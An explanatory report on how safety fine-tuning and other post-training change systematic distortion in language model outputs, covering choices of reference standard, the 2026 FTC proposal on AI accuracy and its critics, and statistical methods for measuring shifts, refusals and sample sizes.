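# How Safety Fine-Tuning Changes Systematic Distortion in Language Model Outputs

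## How training after pretraining changes what a language model says

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which developers build in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. One part of post-training, safety fine-tuning, is meant to reduce harmful, biased or disallowed outputs.

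All of this later training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, and it can also affect answers the developers didn't have in mind. A model could, for example, write stories with fewer stereotypes but also less variety. Researchers therefore need to measure whether safety fine-tuning removes systematic distortion from a model's answers, leaves it in place or adds more. This matters particularly to auditors and regulators, who usually see a model's answers but not its training.

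### One prompt, many answers

A model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

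Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small case. A customer-support system has four possible next steps: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). If z_i is the score of option i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the model can choose. At T = 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637 and denying the request 0.019. At T = 0.5 the figures are 0.869 and 0.001, and at T = 2 they are 0.453 and 0.079. The scores stay the same throughout. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, but it never changes the order of the options. As T approaches zero the top option takes all the probability, and most software treats a setting of exactly zero as an instruction to pick the top token every time.

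A test at temperature zero can't distinguish a model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.51 from one that gives it 0.99. To see the distribution, a tester has to sample and report the temperature with the result. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, discard the less likely tokens before sampling, which can remove rare answers from a test entirely.

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a prompt. Nobody can list all these probabilities for long answers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 sequences of just twenty tokens. Testers instead estimate the distribution by sending the same prompt many times, sorting the answers into categories, such as refusals and non-refusals, and calculating the share in each.

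In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely. Each of the eleven possible answers should therefore appear about 9% of the time. The base model, which is the model after pretraining and before any later training, came fairly close to that. Post-trained versions of the same model returned 7 far too often when asked for one number at a time, even at 70 billion parameters. When the models wrote a whole sequence of numbers in one answer, the overall frequencies were much more even, so a tester who asked once for a long list could miss most of the excess of 7s.

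### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining accounts for most of the data and time used to train a language model. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 on about six trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version needed about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that because text prediction is its only objective, a base model reproduces the patterns in its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity.

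A base model also does not answer questions in the usual sense. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a model with full post-training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

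Three methods account for most of the difference, and developers commonly apply them in the following order.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. It is still trained to predict the next token, but only the tokens in the answer count. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach others followed, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Olmo 3 used more than two million, and other language models wrote most of the answers. Training on another model's answers can pass on its distortions. Ettinger and colleagues took some of the answers for Olmo 3, including those to the safety prompts, from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and they filtered out examples whose reasoning had too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

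In the original version of preference training, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and assigns a score to any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

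*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists reliance on the preferences of a narrow population of labelers among the limits of the original method. Many recent recipes use no new human comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses an existing public reward model to score everything. In the main Olmo 3 preference data, the preferred answer is simply the one from a large model, and the rejected answer is the one from a much smaller model of the same family.

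The third method is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether a number matches the correct answer, code passes its tests, or a reply has the required format. Olmo 3's version also includes open-ended chat, where another language model grades the answer from 0 to 1 because no program can check it.

Some developers use a different order. DeepSeek R1 went through reinforcement learning, then a further round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning again. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models and then use them all to teach a single final model (nine specialists for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4). An effect in such a model may not be traceable to any single stage.

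Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes beyond the format of a model's answers. According to an influential hypothesis from 2023, a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it a format. If so, nearly all distortions of content would come from pretraining. Lambert thinks the hypothesis fails for heavier training, since reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to reason at length and raise its scores on a suite of tests. The excess of 7s also suggests that post-training changes more than format, since the answer is a single number in every case and only the choice of number changed.

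### Where safety training sits

In these recipes, safety fine-tuning consists of safety examples that developers mix into the other stages, rather than a separate stage, plus whatever weight the reward model gives to harmlessness. Olmo 3's developers published all the data, which is unusual, so the safety examples can be counted. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter versions: Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. The shares are calculated from Ettinger and colleagues' counts, and a higher safety score is better.

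| Version and stage | Prompts | Of which safety | Share | Safety score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, supervised | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% | 65.8 |
| Think, preference (DPO) | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% | 67.7 |
| Think, reinforcement | 104,869 | no safety category | – | 70.7 |
| Instruct, supervised | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% | 89.5 |
| Instruct, preference (DPO) | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% | 89.9 |
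| Instruct, reinforcement | 171,950 | no safety category | – | 87.6 |

In every stage, roughly 90% or more of the prompts had some other purpose, such as mathematics, code or general chat. Training for one purpose also changes behavior that the developers were not targeting, and the safety score does not rise and fall with the share of safety data. In the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 during reinforcement learning, and reached 83.6 when the developers ran that stage about three times as long. That stage has no safety category, although some of its chat prompts come from an older collection that included safety prompts. In the Instruct model of the same size, the score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during the preference stage, which had the largest share of safety examples.

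To isolate the effect of the safety examples, a developer would have to train the model twice, with and without them, and keep everything else the same. Ettinger and colleagues ran a similar comparison while choosing their data. Adding up to 100,000 safety examples to a base mix of 100,000 lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding instruction-following examples instead lowered it to 14.6, so the drop may have little to do with safety specifically. They used general benchmarks and did not test for bias or political slant.

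Most published comparisons do not separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training. They compare a base model with its finished chat version, often because only those two versions are available. A finding that "alignment" made a model more or less biased is therefore good evidence about post-training as a whole but weak evidence about the safety examples in it. Even studies that compare individual stages need careful interpretation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints descended from one base model and found that the same training method had different effects depending on the training data.

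### Random error, distortion and shift

Suppose a model gives each integer from 0 to 10 an equal chance, and a tester asks it for a number 100 times. The expected number of 7s is about 9, but random error could easily make it 6 or 12. This error shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 draws, the share of 7s should be within about half a percentage point of 9.1%. If the model returns 7 in 40% of 10,000 draws, random error can't explain the difference.

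Benchmark scores also have random error. Ettinger and colleagues ran their tests three times on each of 14 models. Scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, compared with less than 0.2 for a test of factual recall. A one-point change on GPQA after a training stage is therefore weak evidence that the training had an effect.

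A systematic distortion is a departure from a stated reference standard that persists in the same direction over many samples and many prompts. The standard might be real-world frequencies, a population's opinions or equal treatment, and the choice is often contestable. The choice is easy in the random integer example, because the prompt specifies equal chances. The departure has to persist across prompts because an excess of 7s that disappeared after a slight rewording would only reflect the wording of one prompt.

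A shift is the difference between a model's output distributions before and after a training stage. Measuring it requires both versions of the model but no standard, whereas a distortion can be measured in a single version by comparing its outputs with a standard. An auditor of a closed model has no access to the base model, and so can often establish that a distortion exists but not whether post-training caused it.

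A shift can reduce a distortion, leave it unchanged or create one. For example, a base model might make the nurse a woman in 90 of every 100 short stories, while an auditor uses an even split as the standard. If post-training lowers the figure to 60, the distortion has shrunk. If the prose becomes warmer but the figure stays at 90, the output has shifted a lot but the distortion remains the same. If the figure falls to 20, post-training has replaced one distortion with another in the opposite direction.

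Post-training often makes answers less varied by removing both wrong answers, which is an improvement, and different correct ones, which may not be. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made answers much less varied, and they tested how much of the lost variety had consisted of wrong answers. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming tasks and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

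Published research concentrates on four kinds of distortion. The first is unequal treatment of groups, as when a model rates the same job application lower under a different name. The second is a political or national leaning, which is a consistent tilt toward the views of one party, country or section of the public. The third is narrowing, a loss of variety among a model's answers to the same prompt, as with the 7s. The fourth is misplaced confidence or agreement, as when a model states a guess as firmly as a fact or abandons a correct answer because the user objected.

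## Choosing the standard that makes a difference a distortion

Suppose an auditor asks a model for 10,000 short stories about a nurse, and the model writes "she" for the nurse in 80% of them. In the auditor's country, 88% of nurses are women. With that many stories, random error can't explain the eight-point gap. Whether the gap is a distortion depends on the auditor's reference standard, and the workforce figure is only one possible standard.

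The table compares the same 80% with five standards. All the figures are invented, and two are new to the example: in a survey, 80% of adults said they would use "she" for a nurse in a story, and the base model used "she" in 90% of its stories.

| Reference standard | Comparison figure | Verdict on the model's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world frequencies | 88% of nurses are women | 8 points too low |
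| A population's opinions | 80% of adults would use "she" | No distortion |
| Equal treatment of groups | 50%, if equal treatment means an even split | 30 points too high |
| What users reasonably expect | Depends on the request | None for a single story; 8 points too low if the user asked for a realistic workforce |
| The base model's distribution | 90% before post-training | 10 points lower than before |

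The model writes "she" too rarely measured against the workforce figure of 88% and too often measured against an even split. Retraining cannot satisfy both standards, because at any rate between 50% and 88% the two gaps add up to 38 points, so narrowing one widens the other.

In this example, post-training lowered the share from 90% to 80%. The gap from the workforce figure grew from 2 points to 8, while the gap from an even split shrank from 40 points to 30. A researcher could correctly report from the same data that post-training increased gender bias or reduced it, depending on which standard they used.

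### For and against each standard

Real-world frequencies are the natural standard for factual questions. If a user asks what share of nurses are women, 88% is right and 50% is wrong, and anyone can check the answer against official statistics. Frequencies are a weaker standard for stories, because fiction doesn't have to mirror the workforce. The statistics also vary with the country, the year and the definition of a nurse, and they can reflect past discrimination. A hiring model that recommended men and women at the rates employers used to hire them would match the historical record but repeat any discrimination in it.

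Even accuracy has more than one meaning, so an auditor who wants it has to specify whether it applies to each answer or to the distribution of answers. Suppose the model has to guess the gender of real nurses, 88% of whom are women, with no other information. If it answers "woman" at random 88% of the time, its answers have the right overall distribution, but only about 79% of them are correct (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). If it answers "woman" every time, 88% of its answers are correct, but the distribution is wrong because none of them are "man".

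Many questions have no factual answer, such as whether a government should raise taxes. For these, an auditor can compare the model's answers with a survey of a population's opinions. But no population is the obvious choice for a model with users in a hundred countries. Majorities can also be wrong about facts. And a model that matched the survey exactly would tell some users that taxes should rise and others that they should fall, which may not be what anyone wants from an assistant. David Rozado and Philip Tetlock point out in a 2026 paper on political bias in AI that even a model trained on the preferences of a representative group would reproduce that society's norms and biases at the time.

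Discrimination law supports equal treatment as a standard, and an auditor can test it without outside statistics by sending pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or a pronoun. But for the nurse stories, equal treatment could mean an even split of pronouns, equally competent characters whether the nurse is a man or a woman, or the same departure from the workforce figures in every occupation. A model that wrote "she" exactly half the time would meet the first definition but could still fail the second by making every heroic nurse a man.

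Judging distortion by what users reasonably expect has the advantage of accounting for the purpose of a request. A novelist and a hospital planner can send similar prompts and want different things. But this standard requires evidence about expectations, which differ among users. Oddly, it also means a company can remove a distortion without changing any outputs, by telling users clearly what the model does.

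### Why the base model is not a neutral baseline

Using the base model's own distribution as the standard avoids having to judge what the answers ought to be, but it measures only the shift, which may be an improvement. If a base model repeats a popular myth in 70% of its answers and post-training cuts that to 10%, the shift is large and the answers are more truthful.

The base model learned from text, which is a selective record of the world. The 90% in the nurse example might come from old novels, recruitment pages or the developer's choice of which websites to leave out. The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) make this point, drawing on work by the computational linguist Philip Resnik. They write that a language model is accurate, in the strict technical sense, if it matches the probabilities of the language in its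 training data, even if those probabilities don't match the facts. They conclude that there is no "unaltered" model for developers to return to.

Other people can also influence the training text on purpose. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns about material from state-controlled media in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). A model can absorb the slant of such material in pretraining without any decision by its developer. If fine-tuning then removes the slant, a comparison with the base model would count that as a departure from the baseline.

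### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

The choice of standard is now a legal dispute in the United States. In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to issue a policy statement on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order singled out Colorado's AI law as one that could "force AI models to produce false results". An earlier order on federal purchasing also contrasted accuracy with ideology.

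The FTC (2026) released its proposal on July 1 after a 2–0 vote and took public comments until July 31. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to their decisions.

The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It also treats truth and accuracy as "implicit objectives" of many requests, in a passage that the think tank TechFreedom (2026) quotes. A company that quietly trains its model toward some other goal may therefore deceive its users. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as historical injustices. Under this theory, the company's motive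 is irrelevant, and compliance with a state law is no defense.

Arnold & Porter explain that the theory covers deliberate steering but not hallucinations, the false statements caused by a model's technical limitations, although a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough.

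The FTC's standard is what users reasonably expect. The FTC assumes they expect accuracy, so for factual questions the standard comes close to comparing the outputs with the facts. If a developer secretly trained a model to tell users that half of all nurses are women, the FTC could treat that as deception. It is much less clear how this standard would apply to the stories, because a user who asks for a story isn't asking for a statistic.

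Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, accepts that companies should not mislead users about what their systems are designed to do, but argues that "accuracy" is undefined. Sayyed thinks accuracy works as a benchmark for factual questions, but not for requests such as marriage advice or a persuasive essay, which have no single best output. Sayyed would limit the policy to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it identified.

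The evidence about expectations is also thin. The FTC cites a figure that users accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them. As Sayyed observes, this may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the goals of training. The FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. It also concedes in a footnote that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw". Its main support for the claim that companies are secretly distorting facts is one news report about an employee's remarks. The International Center for Law & Economics, which examined what the major AI providers tell their users, concludes that the FTC may have no viable basis for bringing a case.

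Another of Sayyed's objections applies directly to safety fine-tuning. The FTC's examples of improper steering include "equity" and the avoidance of unequal outcomes, but the FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the Constitution doesn't protect. A user who runs into an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what she asked for. Sayyed argues that the FTC should require disclosure in both cases or in neither, unless it has evidence that users expect one kind of steering and not the other. Users may well expect refusals, since they are a familiar part of using a chatbot, but a survey would have to establish that.

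### The states' reply

In a comment submitted by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), 21 attorneys general, from 20 states and the District of Columbia, reject the idea that there is a neutral output to protect. They argue that companies have always shaped outputs through their choice of data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that each source of a model's answers, including the user's prompt, adds its own biases. They see correcting for bias as an ordinary part of making a product work, and say users may already expect it, just as they expect products to comply with the law.

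The attorneys general also maintain that removing unlawful bias does not make a model less accurate. Two of their examples support this well. In one, a genetic risk tool gave less accurate results for patients who weren't white because its training data came mostly from one racial group, so better data would make it fairer and more accurate. The other is a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because they belong to a protected group. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that screened out applicants above a certain age. A tool meant to find qualified people makes fewer mistakes once it stops rejecting them for their age.

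Correcting for bias can reduce accuracy, as the nurse example shows. An even split of pronouns would move the model further from the workforce figure, making it less accurate in a task that called for realistic staffing. The FTC's concern is reasonable in such cases, but it doesn't justify assuming that every correction for bias reduces accuracy. An auditor can check by measuring bias and accuracy before and after the change.

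The attorneys general also question the exemption for hallucinations. They argue that as the technology improves, developers may become able to prevent many of these errors, and leaving them in would then be a design choice. If they are right, auditors can't treat the boundary between a technical limitation and deliberate steering as permanent.

### The free-speech objections

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC should withdraw the proposal because it violates the First Amendment. They start from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. Training a model also involves choices about what it will and won't express, so they consider those choices protected too. An official would have to examine what the model wrote to apply an accuracy standard, and they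 believe this makes the government a judge of truth.

They ask readers to imagine an agency applying the same policy to newspapers. The agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They write that nobody would regard this as simple consumer protection. They add that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

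They do not think disclosure solves the problem, because a company would have to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy, which is a contested opinion about its own product. They would accept some factual disclosures, such as a model's training sources or its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives the model. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. However, an auditor could learn little about the effects of safety fine-tuning from a system prompt, because fine-tuning changes the model without changing those instructions.

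The comparison with platforms and newspapers is legally unsettled. Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court did not decide the status of AI training in *Moody*, and that Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question. The FTC would probably answer, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC about state regulation of AI but disagrees about companies' speech. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, count more than 1,800 pending AI measures, most of them at state level, and want Congress to replace the patchwork with a national framework. They think Colorado went too far by requiring companies to build certain values into their systems, but that a company that chooses those values itself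 is exercising its right to free speech. To enforce the policy, the FTC would have to compare each company's stated values with its code and outputs, which they see as another form of government control over ideology.

Purnell and Thierer also compare models to video games, which can promote political values without a warning on the box. The comparison fits the nurse stories better than it fits factual questions. Few people use games to look up medical facts or check their legal rights, and a hidden slant does more harm when the user has no reason to suspect one.

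### Where the proposal and Colorado's law stand

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not have the force of law. It would explain how the FTC interprets Section 5, and the courts would decide whether that interpretation is correct.

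The same applies to the FTC's claim that Section 5 can preempt, or override, conflicting state laws. The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can decide whether it does. Sayyed doubts there is a conflict, since a company could adjust its model to satisfy a state and tell its users it has done so. The FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct federal policy by pushing companies toward changes that are hard to disclose fully.

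Colorado's law, the FTC's main example, has changed a good deal since the executive order. The original 2024 act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of high-risk AI systems and required annual impact assessments. xAI challenged it in court, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, 2026. Three days later the court suspended enforcement.

On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the legislature dropped both the duty of care and the impact assessments. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC still objects because AI companies can be liable for discriminatory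 outcomes when customers use their products, which could tempt the companies to alter outputs. But the new law is a weaker example than the old one, because it removed the discrimination duties at the center of xAI's lawsuit and so made many of the company's claims moot (National Law Review, 2026).

The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, who alone can enforce it, must first write detailed rules. xAI then has 28 days to ask the court for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the attorney general has agreed not to enforce either version until the court rules on that request, so the law could be in effect for some time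 before any company is penalized under it.

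## Measuring the shift and tracing it to a training stage

Once an auditor has chosen a reference standard, measuring the shift takes five steps: choose the prompts, sample several answers to each, sort the answers into classes, calculate the distance between two distributions, and calculate an uncertainty interval for the result. One distribution comes from the model under test, and the other from the standard or an earlier version of the same model. Tracing a shift to a training stage is harder because the auditor needs several versions of the model and sometimes the means to train new ones.

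### Choosing prompts and sampling answers

A single wording is a poor test of how a model treats a subject, because a model can give different distributions of answers to questions that mean the same thing. For example, it may answer differently when asked who became British prime minister after Arthur Balfour than when asked who succeeded Balfour in that office. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the total variation in answers into variation within a wording and variation between wordings. If most of it is between wordings, a result from one prompt describes little more than that prompt. The paper also reports that spreading a fixed number of samples over several paraphrases gave a better picture of the model's uncertainty than repeating one wording.

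Sampling several answers to each question reduces only part of the error in a test score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the randomness in the model's answers from the randomness in which questions the test includes. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the final score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

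Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless zero is the setting of interest. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between one-third and one across questions. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature zero, because at zero the model always gives its more likely answer. If the answer is a single token and the developer reveals token probabilities, a tester can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling.

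### Refusals as a separate class

Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, since a reply like "I can't assist with that request" contains nothing to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested what this leaves out. They asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with a history of mental illness, for example how the model would feel about renting a room to one. Two of the models never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. An audit that dropped the refusals would have missed both differences in refusal rates.

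Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues ran them through seven automatic bias detectors, and the detectors that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated refusals as unbiased. The group that the model refused more often therefore appeared to be treated better. One word list, HurtLex, showed a wider gap, but only because it contains the word "can", which the software matched in "I can't". All seven detectors score one response at a time, so none can measure whether one group gets more refusals than another. The remedy is to report each group's refusal rate alongside the bias among completed answers.

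Refusals are also easy to miscount. The search for "I can't" initially missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. That mistake would have lowered Llama's ratio of North Korean to American refusals on the action prompts from 1.76 to 1.15. Some responses are hard to classify because they open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer the question. Kashif and colleagues suggest a third class for these, and *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates refusal, partial refusal and compliance.

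### Measuring one change in several ways

Suppose a base model answers all 1,000 prompts in a test, and 700 of its answers contain a stereotype. After post-training, the model refuses 400 of the prompts and gives stereotypical answers to 420 of the other 600. The rate over all prompts has fallen from 0.70 to 0.42, but the rate among answers is still 0.70. The developer could report a 40% reduction in stereotyping and a critic could report no change, both calculated correctly.

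Let P = (0.70, 0.30, 0) be the base model's probabilities of giving a stereotypical answer, giving any other answer, and refusing. Let Q = (0.42, 0.18, 0.40) be the same probabilities for the tuned model, and let p be the stereotypical share of answers, excluding refusals. Logarithms are natural.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Half the sum of the absolute differences: ½(0.28 + 0.12 + 0.40) | 0.40 |
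| KL divergence from tuned to base | Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x)) | Infinite |
| KL divergence from base to tuned | Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)) | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average KL divergence from P and from Q to their midpoint, (P + Q)/2 | 0.16 |
| Entropy | −Σ P(x) ln P(x), and the same for Q | 0.61 before, 1.04 after |
| Log-odds among answers | ln(p / (1 − p)) | 0.85 before and after |
| Stereotype score | Answer rate × (2p − 1) | 0.40 before, 0.24 after |

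Total variation is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 0.28 moves out of stereotypical answers and 0.12 out of other answers, and all 0.40 goes to refusals. But total variation doesn't show where the probability went. A model that kept answering every prompt and cut its stereotypical answers from 700 to 300 would also score 0.40. Pooling the prompts, as in this example, can also hide changes, because an increase in stereotypes about nurses could cancel out a decrease in stereotypes about engineers. Calculating total variation for each prompt and then averaging avoids this, but requires many answers per prompt.

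KL divergence is infinite in one direction because the tuned model refused some requests and the base model refused none in the test. But a model with a true refusal rate of 0.3% could produce no refusals in 1,000 answers. If the base model's true rate were 0.1%, the divergence would be about 2.1, and at 0.01% it would be about 3.0, so the figure depends mostly on a probability too small for the test to measure. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses total variation partly for this reason, and partly because it gives the same result in both directions. Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric and never exceeds 0.69, but it has no simple interpretation and, like total variation, doesn't show the direction of a change.

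Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the classes. It rises in the example even though the only new kind of response is a refusal, so an auditor who used it to measure variety would conclude that the tuned model had become more varied. It also ignores which class is which, so a model that gives 70% stereotypical answers has the same entropy as one that gives 70% non-stereotypical answers. The result also depends on how the auditor defines the classes. Counting "USA" and "the United States" as different answers inflates entropy, so some researchers first merge answers with the same meaning and calculate what they call semantic entropy. This measure still treats all answers with different meanings as equally different, even when some are close in meaning.

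Log-odds suit questions with two options, such as which of two countries acted more justifiably in a dispute. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) uses a scale on which a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the favored country and a score of 3 means about 20 to 1. The measure ignores any response other than the two options. The base version of Mistral 7B put only 0.04% of its probability on the two answer letters, so its log-odds compare two answers it would almost never give.

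The stereotype score in the table follows BBQ, a widely used benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The score is the lean among answers multiplied by the share of questions the model answers. If refusals count as "unknown", they alone lower the score from 0.40 to 0.24 in the example. The score can also rise when a model becomes more cautious. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) found that tuning raised the ambiguous score of Llama 3.2 3B from 12.0 to 15.7, on a scale from −100 to 100. The tuned model had replaced anti-stereotypical answers with "unknown" more often than stereotypical ones, so its remaining answers leaned further toward the stereotype.

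Essays and stories don't fall into a few classes, so researchers compare them using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The average distance between the embeddings of several answers to one prompt measures their diversity. Another measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct answers the sample effectively contains, from 1 if all are the same to 16 if sixteen answers are all unrelated. Neither measure shows whether the variety is useful, since wrong answers add to it. Both can also miss small differences, because two stories that differ only in "he" and "she" may have nearly identical embeddings. Counting distinct word sequences can give the opposite result. In one creative-writing test by Karouzos and colleagues, post-training made the stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning.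 The word-based measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Why the rate among answers can mislead

In the example, the rate of 0.70 among answers doesn't show that the model's tendency to stereotype is unchanged, because the two versions answered different sets of prompts. Suppose the tuned model refused the 400 prompts most likely to draw out a stereotype, and the base model had given stereotypical answers to 360 of them. The base model would then have given 340 stereotypical answers to the other 600 prompts, or 57%, and the tuned model's 70% on those prompts would be an increase. If the base model had given only 160 stereotypical answers to the refused prompts, its rate on the other 600 would have been 90%, and the tuned model's 70% would be a decrease.

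An auditor with access to both versions of the model can check whether fine-tuning changed the answers or only removed some of them by comparing the versions on the 600 prompts that both answered. The totals alone aren't enough to tell. It is safest to report the refusal rate, the stereotypical rate over all prompts, and the stereotypical rate among answers, and to note that the last describes only the answers that remain after refusals.

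### How many answers a test needs

For a simple rate, the required number of independent answers is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The worst case is p = 0.5, and a margin of 3 percentage points then requires about 1,067 answers. Detecting a shift takes more, because both versions have random error. For the same margin on the difference between two rates, the tester needs about 2,130 answers from each version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. Miller recommends calculating the difference question by question, since versions of a model tend to find the same questions easy or hard and much of the error then cancels out.

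Refusals also reduce the sample size. In the example, the tuned model's rate over all 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, but its rate among the 600 answers has a margin of 3.7.

These figures assume independent answers, which bias tests rarely provide. Testers often write a few dozen templates and fill each with many names or groups, so answers to the same template tend to resemble each other. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, shows how many times larger the sample has to be:

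DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average number of answers per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same template. Take 1,000 answers from 50 templates, with 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 4.8, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 208 independent ones and the worst-case margin is 6.8 points. A margin of 3 points would require about 5,100 answers from some 256 templates. Adding more names to the original 50 templates would hardly help, because at this correlation they can never be worth more than 250 independent answers.

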